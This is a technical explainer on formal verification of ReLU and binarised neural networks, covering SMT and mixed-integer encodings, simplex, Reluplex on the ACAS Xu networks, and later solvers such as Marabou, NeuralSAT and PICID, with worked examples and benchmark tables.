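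Katz and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2016 method by Huang and colleagues, which replaces the neighbourhood of an image with a finite set of points. The method's proofs hold only if those points represent the whole neighbourhood.

### Two linear cases per ReLU

Linear real arithmetic can cover all the points at once. Training has already set the weights, so a neuron's sum only ever multiplies a variable by a constant, as the theory requires. The ReLU is the one step that is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. For a = max(0, x), the encoding is

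(x ≥ 0 ∧ a = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ a = 0)

The left half describes the active phase and the right half describes the inactive phase. Both include x = 0, but the overlap is harmless because both give a = 0 there.

To turn this into clauses, the encoder adds a Boolean variable p that is true in the active phase:

(¬p ∨ x ≥ 0), (¬p ∨ a = x), (p ∨ x ≤ 0), (p ∨ a = 0)

Albarghouthi writes the same thing as two implications and extends it to any function made of finitely many linear pieces. Max pooling over two values, for example, gives x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ when x₂ ≥ x₁. The formula for the whole network joins the formulas for its neurons with "and", so its length grows only linearly with the network's size.

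Once a solver has chosen a phase for every ReLU, each layer is a linear function of the previous one, so the output is a linear function of the input. The description of the network then contains no "or", and the solver has to decide whether a list of linear equations and inequalities has a common solution. If it does, and all the constants are rational, there is also a rational solution, which the solver can write down as an exact counterexample.

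### A query with two ReLUs

Take the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 2. Can y reach 1.5? Write a for ReLU(x) and b for ReLU(x − 1). The query is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 2, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), y = a − b, y ≥ 1.5

Two ReLUs have four combinations of phases:

| Phase of a | Phase of b | Condition on x | Output y | Why y ≥ 1.5 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 | 1 is less than 1.5 |
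| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | x is at most 1 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 is less than 1.5 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 | 1 − x | no such x exists |

None of the four has a solution, so the query is unsatisfiable and y never reaches 1.5.

For each combination, a short calculation can confirm this without any search. When a is active and b is inactive, it uses five of the constraints, rearranged so that the right-hand side is 0:

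| Constraint | Rearranged |
|---|---|
| y ≥ 1.5 | 1.5 − y ≤ 0 |
| y = a − b | y − a + b = 0 |
| a = x | a − x = 0 |
| b = 0 | −b = 0 |
| x ≤ 1 | x − 1 ≤ 0 |

Adding up the rearranged column cancels every variable and leaves 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false. The five constraints therefore cannot all hold.

This is a Farkas certificate. In general, such a certificate assigns each constraint a multiplier so that the multiplied constraints add up to a false statement about constants. The multipliers of inequalities cannot be negative, because a negative factor would reverse the inequality. By Farkas's lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. A checker needs only to multiply and add to verify the certificate. But each certificate covers only the phases it relies on, so a proof for a whole network may need a great many.

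### How simplex decides a list of inequalities

The solver needs a method that finds either a solution or a certificate that none exists. SMT solvers generally use a version of the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. The original method searches for the best solution according to some linear measure. A theory solver can use any solution, so it can omit the part of the method that improves a solution once found.

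Albarghouthi demonstrates the method on three inequalities:

- x + y ≥ 0
- −2x + y ≥ 2
- −10x + y ≥ −5

The solver gives each left-hand side a name, s₁ = x + y, s₂ = −2x + y and s₃ = −10x + y. The inequalities then become simple bounds, s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 2 and s₃ ≥ −5. Initially x and y are the free variables, which the solver may change directly, while s₁, s₂ and s₃ follow from the equations. (Textbooks call the free variables non-basic and the others basic.) The solver starts with every variable at 0 and repairs one violated bound at a time:

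| Step | x | y | s₁ (at least 0) | s₂ (at least 2) | s₃ (at least −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, too small | 0 |
| Lower x until s₂ = 2 | −1 | 0 | −1, too small | 2 | 10 |
| Raise y until s₁ = 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 22/3 |

After the first repair, the solver exchanges the roles of x and s₂, a step called a pivot. It solves the equation that defines s₂ for x, which gives x = 0.5y − 0.5s₂, and substitutes this into the other equations. Now s₂ is free and stays at 2 until the solver changes it, while x depends on y. This is why x moves in the last row although the solver changed only y. All three bounds now hold, so the solver returns x = −2/3 and y = 2/3.

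A repair can break another bound, as the first one did here, so the solver might loop forever. To prevent this, it keeps the variables in a fixed order and always picks the first one that qualifies. Under this rule it never returns to the same set of free variables, and since there are finitely many such sets, it must stop.

If a bound fails and no free variable can move in a direction that would help, the system has no solution. Albarghouthi's example is x + y ≥ 0, −x − 2y ≥ 2 and −x + y ≥ 1. With s₁, s₂ and s₃ again naming the left-hand sides, two pivots lead to the equation

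s₃ = −3s₁ − 2s₂

The bounds require s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 2 and s₃ ≥ 1, but in this equation the first two force s₃ ≤ −4. The equation's coefficients provide the certificate, since three times the first inequality plus twice the second plus the third gives 0 ≥ 5.

The same thing happens in the query with two ReLUs. When a is active and b is inactive, the output equals x, so substitution leaves y = x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. Simplex starts at x = y = 0, raises x to 1.5 to repair the bound on y, and exchanges the two variables. Now x exceeds its upper bound of 1, and lowering it would also lower y, which is already at its minimum, so the solver reports that this combination has no solution.

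### Clauses from the theory solver

In DPLL(T), the SAT engine chooses the phases and simplex checks the resulting constraints. Let p be true when a is active and q be true when b is active. The clauses for the two ReLUs do not connect the atoms x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, so they allow all four combinations of p and q, even though no input makes b active while a is inactive.

Suppose the engine tries that combination first. The clauses make x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 both true, and simplex finds the contradiction. The theory solver returns the clause

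¬(x ≤ 0) ∨ ¬(x ≥ 1)

Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, call an explanation of this kind a theory lemma. Together with the clauses of the encoding, it implies (p ∨ ¬q), which means that a must be active whenever b is. A full run could go as follows:

| Engine's choice | Constraints that clash | Resulting clause |
|---|---|---|
| a inactive, b active | x ≤ 0, x ≥ 1 | (p ∨ ¬q) |
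| a active, b active | a = x, b = x − 1, y = a − b, y ≥ 1.5 | (¬p ∨ ¬q) |
| a active, b inactive | a = x, b = 0, x ≤ 1, y = a − b, y ≥ 1.5 | (¬p ∨ q) |
| a inactive, b inactive | a = 0, b = 0, y = a − b, y ≥ 1.5 | (p ∨ q) |

No values of p and q make all four clauses true, so the SAT engine can now report "unsatisfiable" by itself. The clause in the first row doesn't depend on the condition y ≥ 1.5, so it remains valid for any other query about this network, while the other three hold only for this query.

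The run would need three calls to simplex instead of four if the formula also contained b ≥ 0. The definition of a ReLU implies this bound, but simplex cannot use it until the engine has chosen a phase for b. With the bound in the formula, a = 0 already gives y = −b ≤ 0. The theory solver can then return the single-literal clause (p), which excludes both combinations with a inactive.

### The mixed-integer form

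An integer-programming solver accepts no "or", so the encoding replaces it with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. The encoder also needs numbers l and u such that the ReLU's input x always lies between them, with l < 0 < u. Four inequalities then describe a = max(0, x):

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ x
- a ≤ u × δ
- a ≤ x − l × (1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ x, which together with a ≥ x gives a = x. The third only requires a ≤ u, which already holds. If δ is 0, the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0. The last becomes a ≤ x − l, which has no effect because x is never below l. These are big-M constraints, like those for binarised neurons, with the bounds l and u as the large constants.

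The bounds must be correct. If the encoder set u to 1 for an input x that can reach 2, the inequalities x ≤ a ≤ 1 would exclude every x above 1. The solver might then miss a counterexample there and wrongly report that the property holds.

The encoder can find valid bounds by working through the network layer by layer and computing the smallest and largest value each sum could have. In the query, x lies between −1 and 2, so the input x − 1 of the other ReLU lies between −2 and 1. If a sum can never be negative, or never positive, its ReLU has only one phase and needs no δ. For example, if x were between −1 and 0.5, b would always be 0.

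Bounds that are valid but too wide leave the encoding exact and make it slower to solve. As with binarised networks, the solver first lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating δ from the four inequalities then leaves the upper limit

a ≤ u × (x − l)/(u − l)

With the bounds −1 and 2, this is a ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. The solver maximises y under these weaker constraints and gets 4/3, at x = 1. This is above the true maximum of 1 but still below 1.5, so the property holds and the solver never has to choose a phase. With bounds of −10 and 10 for both ReLUs, the limit on y would have been 5.5, and the solver would have had to branch.

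The form with "or" needs no bounds. Albarghouthi regards the two forms as equally expressive and expects integer programming to be faster in some cases. He prefers SMT because it can combine theories. For instance, one formula could encode both a network and the program that prepares its text, using a theory of strings for the program and arithmetic for the network.

### The cost of trying every case

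Algorithms can decide linear inequalities without any "or" in polynomial time. But each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations, and in the worst case the solver calls simplex for each one. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice, with both SMT and mixed-integer encodings, so the direct method works only for very small networks.

Many combinations of ReLU phases cannot be produced by any input. If a network has one input, x, and one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs, each ReLU changes phase at no more than one value of x. These values divide the line into at most 21 intervals, so at most 21 of the 1,048,576 combinations can occur. With two inputs the maximum is 211, and with 20 inputs all 1,048,576 may be possible.

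The SAT engine has to learn which combinations are impossible, and it needs fewer lemmas when each one excludes many combinations. Suppose the 20 ReLUs with one input all become active as x grows, each at a different value. Then 19 clauses like (p ∨ ¬q), one for each neighbouring pair, exclude every impossible combination. A solver that excluded only one complete combination at a time would need 1,048,555 clauses. But short lemmas cannot reduce the number of combinations that do occur, and the solver still has to show that each of those satisfies the property.

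### Early attempts

Leofante and colleagues trace the subject to a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski, which gave an analytical way to guarantee a network's accuracy without a solver. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, published by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010, verified a network with six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. In the 141 training examples, the position always lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The property to verify was that the prediction should never leave a given range.

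The hidden neurons used the sigmoid, which linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. Pulina and Tacchella therefore divided the sigmoid's input into slices of width p. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so its value rises by at most p/4 within a slice, and the formula allowed any value in that range. This made the encoding sound but incomplete. When the solver, HySAT, found a counterexample, the program ran the real network on it. If the network behaved correctly, the program narrowed the slices and tried again.

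It proved that the prediction always stays between −0.575 and 0.575 metres. For the narrower range of −0.55 to 0.55 metres, it found a real counterexample, in which the prediction was at least 20 centimetres outside the range of the training data. The network's typical error was only 2.4 centimetres, which its designers would normally have considered very good.

Narrower slices were expensive. Pulina and Tacchella measured the cost on an easier property, that the prediction stays between −0.65 and 0.65 metres:

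| Slice width p | Variables in HySAT | Clauses in HySAT | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Each slice adds a case for its neuron. Using ten times as many slices for each of three neurons gives 1,000 times as many combinations, and the solving time rose by a factor of about 230 and then about 3,200. The widest slices were already enough to prove this property. Starting with wide slices and narrowing them only when necessary kept the total time below seven seconds for every range tested.

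The program added each false counterexample to the training data, labelled with the network's own output, and retrained the network. After this retraining, the program could prove a range of −0.45 to 0.45 metres.

Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later evaluated the leading SMT solvers of the time on networks of this type, still with at most 20 hidden neurons. In a survey they co-wrote, Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding hardly scales to deep networks. They add that a 2015 attempt by Scheibler and colleagues, which used an SMT solver for non-linear arithmetic, had essentially the same limits. By 2017, Katz and colleagues were proving properties of networks with 300 ReLUs with Reluplex, a solver that postpones choosing phases for as long as it can.

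## How do solvers for ReLU networks avoid trying every case?

With the direct encoding, simplex can use a ReLU only after the SAT engine has chosen its phase. Reluplex gives the ReLUs to simplex together with the linear constraints, and many ReLUs never need a phase. Katz and colleagues extended the SMT theory with atoms for one variable being the ReLU of another, so a network and a linear property become a conjunction of atoms, with no "or".

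### Repairing a ReLU instead of splitting it

Simplex starts with values that violate some bounds and repairs them one by one. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way. It represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, b for the input and f for the output, and allows f to differ from max(0, b) during the search. To repair a mismatch, the solver can change f to max(0, b) or, if f is not negative, change b to f. Either change may violate other constraints, which the solver then repairs.

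Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on their toy network, which computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The query asks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. The linear constraints are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, and neither f₁ nor f₂ can be negative. Every variable starts at 0:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
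| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f₁ + f₂ |
| 2. Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
| 3. Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ differs from x |
| 4. Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ differs from −x |
| 5. Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The query is therefore satisfiable, with x = 0.5, and the solver never chose a phase for either ReLU.

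The solver repairs the equations with ordinary simplex steps. Each equation has a variable that measures its error, such as y − f₁ − f₂, with both bounds set to 0. When an equation is violated, this variable is out of bounds, and the solver brings it back with a pivot followed by an update.

In step 3, the solver could instead have lowered f₁ to 0, which would have undone step 2. Repairs can repeat in a cycle like this, so Reluplex counts them for each ReLU. When the count reaches five, a number Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, the solver splits that ReLU into its two phases. The network has finitely many ReLUs to split, so the search always ends.

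Repairs lead to counterexamples, but a proof needs a contradiction in every branch. Reluplex can find a contradiction while the phases of many ReLUs are still not fixed. If 250 ReLUs have no fixed phase when the linear constraints contradict each other, that contradiction rules out all 2²⁵⁰ combinations of their phases.

### Bound tightening and backjumping

As in the mixed-integer form, a ReLU needs no split if the bounds on its input allow only one phase. Reluplex keeps tightening these bounds during the search. For example, let b = 2u − w, with u between 1 and 3 and w between 0 and 1. Then b is at least 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the ReLU is active and the solver can replace it with f = b.

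In the toy network, bound tightening determines which case applies to each ReLU before the search begins. Since x lies between 0 and 1, b₁ = x is never negative and b₂ = −x is never positive.

Each new bound may tighten others, so one split can settle many more ReLUs in later layers. Katz and colleagues often observed that after they split about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest. With 300 ReLUs, that means splitting about 30, which creates at most about a billion branches.

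Tightening bounds takes time, and simplex solvers usually do little of it. Reluplex tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and goes through all the equations once every few thousand pivots.

If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current branch is impossible. As in CDCL, the solver can then jump back over splits that did not contribute to the contradiction. For example, if the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, the solver undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

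Another shortcut helps only with finding counterexamples. If the lower bound of b is barely below zero, say −0.001, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, but finding none doesn't prove that the property holds, because the solver skipped some of the permitted inputs.

### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

The original ACAS Xu software looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The network scores each of the five possible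 advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of these networks. For each query, a solver had four hours to determine whether a given output could reach a given constant.

| Solver | Queries solved | Solving times |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 (SMT) | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 (SMT) | 0 of 8 | – |
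| Yices (SMT) | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT (SMT) | 2 of 8 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi (integer programming) | 3 of 8 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 s |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which is at least ten times faster but allows rounding errors. Gurobi was quick when it could answer without splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

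All eight queries were satisfiable, so this test did not compare how well the solvers prove that a query is unsatisfiable. It may also understate what Gurobi could do, because the Gurobi encoding used one very large constant M for every ReLU instead of tighter bounds calculated from the network.

The main experiment checked ten properties of the aircraft's behaviour. The times and splits are totals over all networks with the stated result.

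| Property | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 proved | 110 h | 1,522,384 |
| | 4 timeouts | – | – |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved | 8 min | 88,388 |
| | 35 counterexamples | 23 h | 284,515 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
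| 4. If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 h | 548,496 |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
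| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 counterexample | 11 h | 116,697 |
| 9. If the intruder is near and the last advice was "weak right", the advice is "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 h | 227,002 |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (for a different network and region from property 6) | 1 proved | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

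Of the 171 queries, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. The solved queries took about ten days of computing and three million splits. The longest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property, so Reluplex never had to split most of the ReLUs on any branch.

The 35 counterexamples to property 2 did not lead to changes in the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 exposed an error. The network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

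Katz and colleagues also tested robustness at five input points for one network. At one point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and four hours for 0.1. Allowing larger changes gives each neuron a wider range of possible values, so fewer ReLUs have a fixed phase from the start.

### Planet and Marabou

Reluplex supports only ReLUs, but many image classifiers also use max pooling. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues) works around this by running Reluplex only on a network's fully connected layers, so the proofs cover changes to the extracted features, not to the pixels. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, a solver that handles max pooling directly.

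Planet keeps the SAT engine of the SMT scheme, including clause learning, but changes the theory solver. Before the engine makes a new decision, a linear-programming solver checks an approximation of the whole network. ReLUs with a chosen phase have exact linear constraints. A ReLU whose phase is still undecided has the looser constraints that the mixed-integer form gives when δ can take any value from 0 to 1. On a graph of output against input, these constraints form a triangle that contains both phases. If the approximation has no solution, no choice of the remaining phases can produce one, so the engine can abandon the branch.

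A narrower range for the ReLU's input makes the triangle smaller. Planet therefore uses the linear program to find each neuron's smallest and largest possible values, rebuilds the triangles from these bounds, and can repeat the process. The linear program includes the negated property, which often gives tighter bounds than the network alone would. This is safe because the solver needs to consider only inputs that violate the property.

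After a contradiction, Planet looks for a short clause by a method called elastic filtering. Suppose the engine has fixed 30 phases and the linear program has no solution. The filter then works as follows:

1. It lets the constraints of each phase be violated by some amount and minimises a weighted sum of these amounts.
2. It makes the phase with the largest violation strict again.
3. It repeats these steps until the strict phases alone have no solution.

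The learned clause contains only the strict phases. If three phases are enough to cause the conflict, the clause excludes that combination whatever the other 27 phases are. However, every conflict requires solving several more linear programs.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Planet's approximation as tighter than Reluplex's, but criticises Planet for lacking a rule to choose which ReLU to split first.

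Marabou succeeded Reluplex in 2019, and version 2.0 followed in 2024. It still uses simplex for the linear constraints and splits ReLUs when necessary, but it also computes approximate bounds for the neurons. For each ReLU with input b and output f, it adds a third variable, a = f − b, which can never be negative. Setting the upper bound of a to 0 forces f = b, the active phase, and setting the upper bound of f to 0 gives the inactive phase. Choosing a phase therefore changes only one bound, and the equations stay the same throughout the search. Marabou can also divide a query into smaller ones and solve them in parallel.

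### Branch and bound with linear bounds

Most current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, use branch and bound, according to Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. For each branch, the verifier computes bounds on the neurons and then does one of three things:

- If the bounds rule out a violation, it closes the branch.
- If it finds an input that violates the property, it returns that input and stops.
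- Otherwise it picks an open ReLU and creates a branch for each phase.

The method depends on computing tight bounds quickly. The earlier query asks whether y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) can reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 2. Let a and b now stand for the outputs of the first and second ReLUs. Bounding them separately gives a ≤ 2 and b ≥ 0, so y ≤ 2, which does not answer the question. The bound is loose because a reaches 2 only when x = 2, and b is then 1 instead of 0.

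Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formula. The top edge of the triangle gives a ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. For b, the verifier can use b ≥ λ(x − 1) with any slope λ between 0 and 1, because a ReLU's output is never below its input or below 0. Together these give

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − λ(x − 1).

With λ = 0 or λ = 1, the right-hand side still reaches 2 somewhere in the range. But with λ = 2/3, x cancels and y ≤ 4/3 for every input, which proves the property without a split. The linear program for the mixed-integer form gave the same limit, but here the verifier doesn't need the simplex method.

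α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes by following a gradient, much as training adjusts weights. The slopes are the α in its name, and the β are multipliers that bring the branch's own conditions into the bound. In the branch where the second ReLU is inactive, for instance, y = a and the limit 2(x + 1)/3 again reaches 2 at x = 2, although the branch permits only x ≤ 1. The verifier can add β(1 − x), which is never negative in this branch, to the right-hand side. With β = 2/3, x cancels again and the limit is 4/3.

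Every slope in the permitted range and every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics card can do for many branches at once.

Like the SMT scheme, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and checks after each split. Bound propagation does most of what simplex did, and a search tree replaces the SAT engine. In its basic form, branch and bound discards the reason for a contradiction when it closes a branch, so it may have to rediscover the same contradiction elsewhere in the tree.

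### Bringing back clause learning

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) combines this kind of bound propagation with a CDCL search in a solver called NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT has one Boolean variable per ReLU, which is true when the ReLU is active. Initially the formula contains only clauses of the form (p ∨ ¬p), which are always true, so all the SAT engine's information about the network comes from the theory solver.

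Their example has inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and computes

- h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1

The property is that y never exceeds 0. Let p₁ and p₂ be true when h₁ and h₂ are active.

| Step | Phases fixed | Upper bound on y | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | Decides that h₂ is inactive |
| 2 | h₂ inactive | −1 | Finds a conflict, learns (p₂) and undoes the decision |
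| 3 | h₂ active | 0.5 | Deduces that h₁ is active |
| 4 | both active | −0.5 | Finds a conflict that depends on no decision, so the property holds |

The deduction in step 3 uses the condition for h₂ to be active, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ cannot be negative. The input to h₁ is therefore at least −0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5. The theory solver passes this result to the SAT engine, so the solver never has to try h₁ in its inactive phase.

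NeuralSAT chooses the next ReLU to split by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the bounds on the output. It restarts after reaching a set limit, for example 300 branches or 50 seconds. A restart cancels all decisions but keeps the learned clauses, and the solver then splits the ReLUs in a different order. Restarts would help plain branch and bound much less, because that method keeps no clauses from the previous attempt.

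Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a difficult benchmark. They say that both Reluplex and Planet sacrificed clause learning by moving the case splits into the theory solver. But in Ehlers's own description of Planet, the SAT solver learns clauses as usual. A clearer difference is that NeuralSAT uses fast bound propagation, while Planet relies on linear programs.

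### Reading a clause from a proof

A clause learned from a conflict rules out more cases if it omits the decisions that played no part in the conflict. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) derives such clauses from the proof of the contradiction, which avoids the repeated linear programs of elastic filtering. The solver restores the full DPLL(T) scheme, using CaDiCaL as the SAT solver and Marabou as the theory solver.

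When Marabou finds that a branch is impossible, it produces a Farkas certificate, a combination of constraints that adds up to a false statement. PICID builds a clause by checking where each bound in the certificate came from. Bounds from the original query need no literal. For a bound that comes from a decision, PICID adds the negation of that decision. If Marabou derived the bound earlier in the search, PICID examines the proof of that bound in the same way.

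In their example, three inputs i₁, i₂ and i₃ lie between 0 and 1, and the output is ReLU(2i₂ + i₃) − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). The solver must determine whether the output can be −2 or less. Suppose it decides that ReLU(i₁ − i₂) is active. This ReLU then equals i₁ − i₂, and the other is at least 2i₂ + i₃, so the output is at least 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁. That is never below −1, so the output cannot be −2 or less. The proof uses only one decision, so the learned clause has a single literal, which means that this ReLU must be inactive. If the solver had fixed 20 other phases first, none of them would appear in the clause.

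Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format but lacks the new search. The speed-up in the last column is calculated from average times for proofs on queries that all the methods solved.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved by PICID | PICID on 16 cores | Speed-up of PICID without parallel solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
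| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 122 | 137 | 155 | 2.3 |
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 2.7 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 1,080 | 780 | 866 | 895 | 5.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 512–1,024 | 540 | 201 | 234 | 269 | 4.6 |

The gains were less consistent for counterexamples. PICID found them between 0.66 and 2.9 times as fast as Marabou, depending on the benchmark, and on the digits it found only 25 compared with Marabou's 36. The experiment does not isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID also chooses its splits differently. On one CERSYVE query, PICID reported a proof although Marabou had found a counterexample. Rounding errors may be the cause, and the certificate marked the steps that PICID could not confirm.

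NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries. On the queries that every method solved, it averaged 49 seconds per proof, compared with 226 for PICID. Both solvers learn clauses, so the difference probably comes mainly from NeuralSAT's bound propagation, which PICID omits because such bounds are hard to certify. The general SMT solver CVC5 solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours in preliminary tests, so specialised treatment of ReLUs was still necessary years after the first Reluplex experiments.

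*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a design with many of the same elements. Each ReLU has one literal for each phase, and exactly one of the two must be true. The solver uses an approximation while the phase is undecided and exact linear constraints once it is fixed. When a set of phases causes a contradiction, the solver learns a clause from it.

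### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Users often run a series of similar queries. For example, to find the largest ε for which a network is robust at an image, they narrow the range by testing one value after another. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues instead let Marabou keep the conflicts it finds in one query and reuse them in a later query that permits only a subset of the same inputs.

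A query can soundly reuse conflicts from an earlier query with a larger ε, because the earlier query covered all the same inputs. For example, if no input within 0.1 of an image changes the label while neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, then no input within 0.05 does either. A query with a larger ε cannot reuse conflicts from a smaller one, because it includes inputs that the smaller one did not cover. Within each query, Marabou first computes its usual bounds, and a SAT solver then checks the chosen phases against the inherited clauses.

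Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, they searched for the largest ε, to within 0.001, for each of 1,000 handwritten digits. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of digits completed within the time limit from 160 to 185.

The second task came from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system. When a query timed out, the verifier split its input region in two and passed the conflicts on to both halves. For the 491 queries that needed splitting, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. Another 189 queries did not need splitting and so could not have benefited.

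The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the verifier could reuse. On those images, reusing conflicts reduced the average set only from 849 to 844 pixels, but it usually helped the verifier reach small sets sooner.

The inherited clauses seldom had any effect. In the search for ε, the verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per digit, but these closed a branch or fixed a phase only about eight times. For the traffic signs, it recorded 92 conflicts, which had an effect about twice. One reason may be that each clause lists every decision on the failed branch, so it applies only when nearly all of them recur. Shorter clauses, such as those that PICID extracts from its proofs, would apply more often.

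## Which verification problems are decidable, and how hard are they?

Whether a verification problem is decidable, and how hard it is, depends mainly on the activation function and on how the network represents numbers. For binarised and ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. For networks with sigmoid activations, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable, meaning whether any program could always give the correct answer.

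### Binarised networks

A binarised network with n input bits has only 2ⁿ possible inputs, so every query is decidable. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, because running the network once checks an n-bit candidate.

To prove that it is NP-complete, it is enough to translate every SAT formula into a network query of similar size. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, give such a translation. They write "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, and use three kinds of neuron:

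- NOT: sign(−x)
- OR of three literals: sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2)
- AND of m clauses: sign(y₁ + … + yₘ − (m − 1))

If all three literals of a clause are false, the OR neuron's sum is −3 + 2 = −1. A single true literal raises it to 1. The AND neuron's sum is 1 when every clause is true, and each false clause lowers it by 2. (The preprint has a slip here. It gives the AND neuron's output as −1 in both cases, but the output is 1 when all clauses are true.)

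The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) becomes a network with two OR neurons and one AND neuron:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | sign(3) = 1 | sign(−1) = −1 | sign(−1) = −1 |
| 1, −1, −1 | sign(1) = 1 | sign(1) = 1 | sign(1) = 1 |

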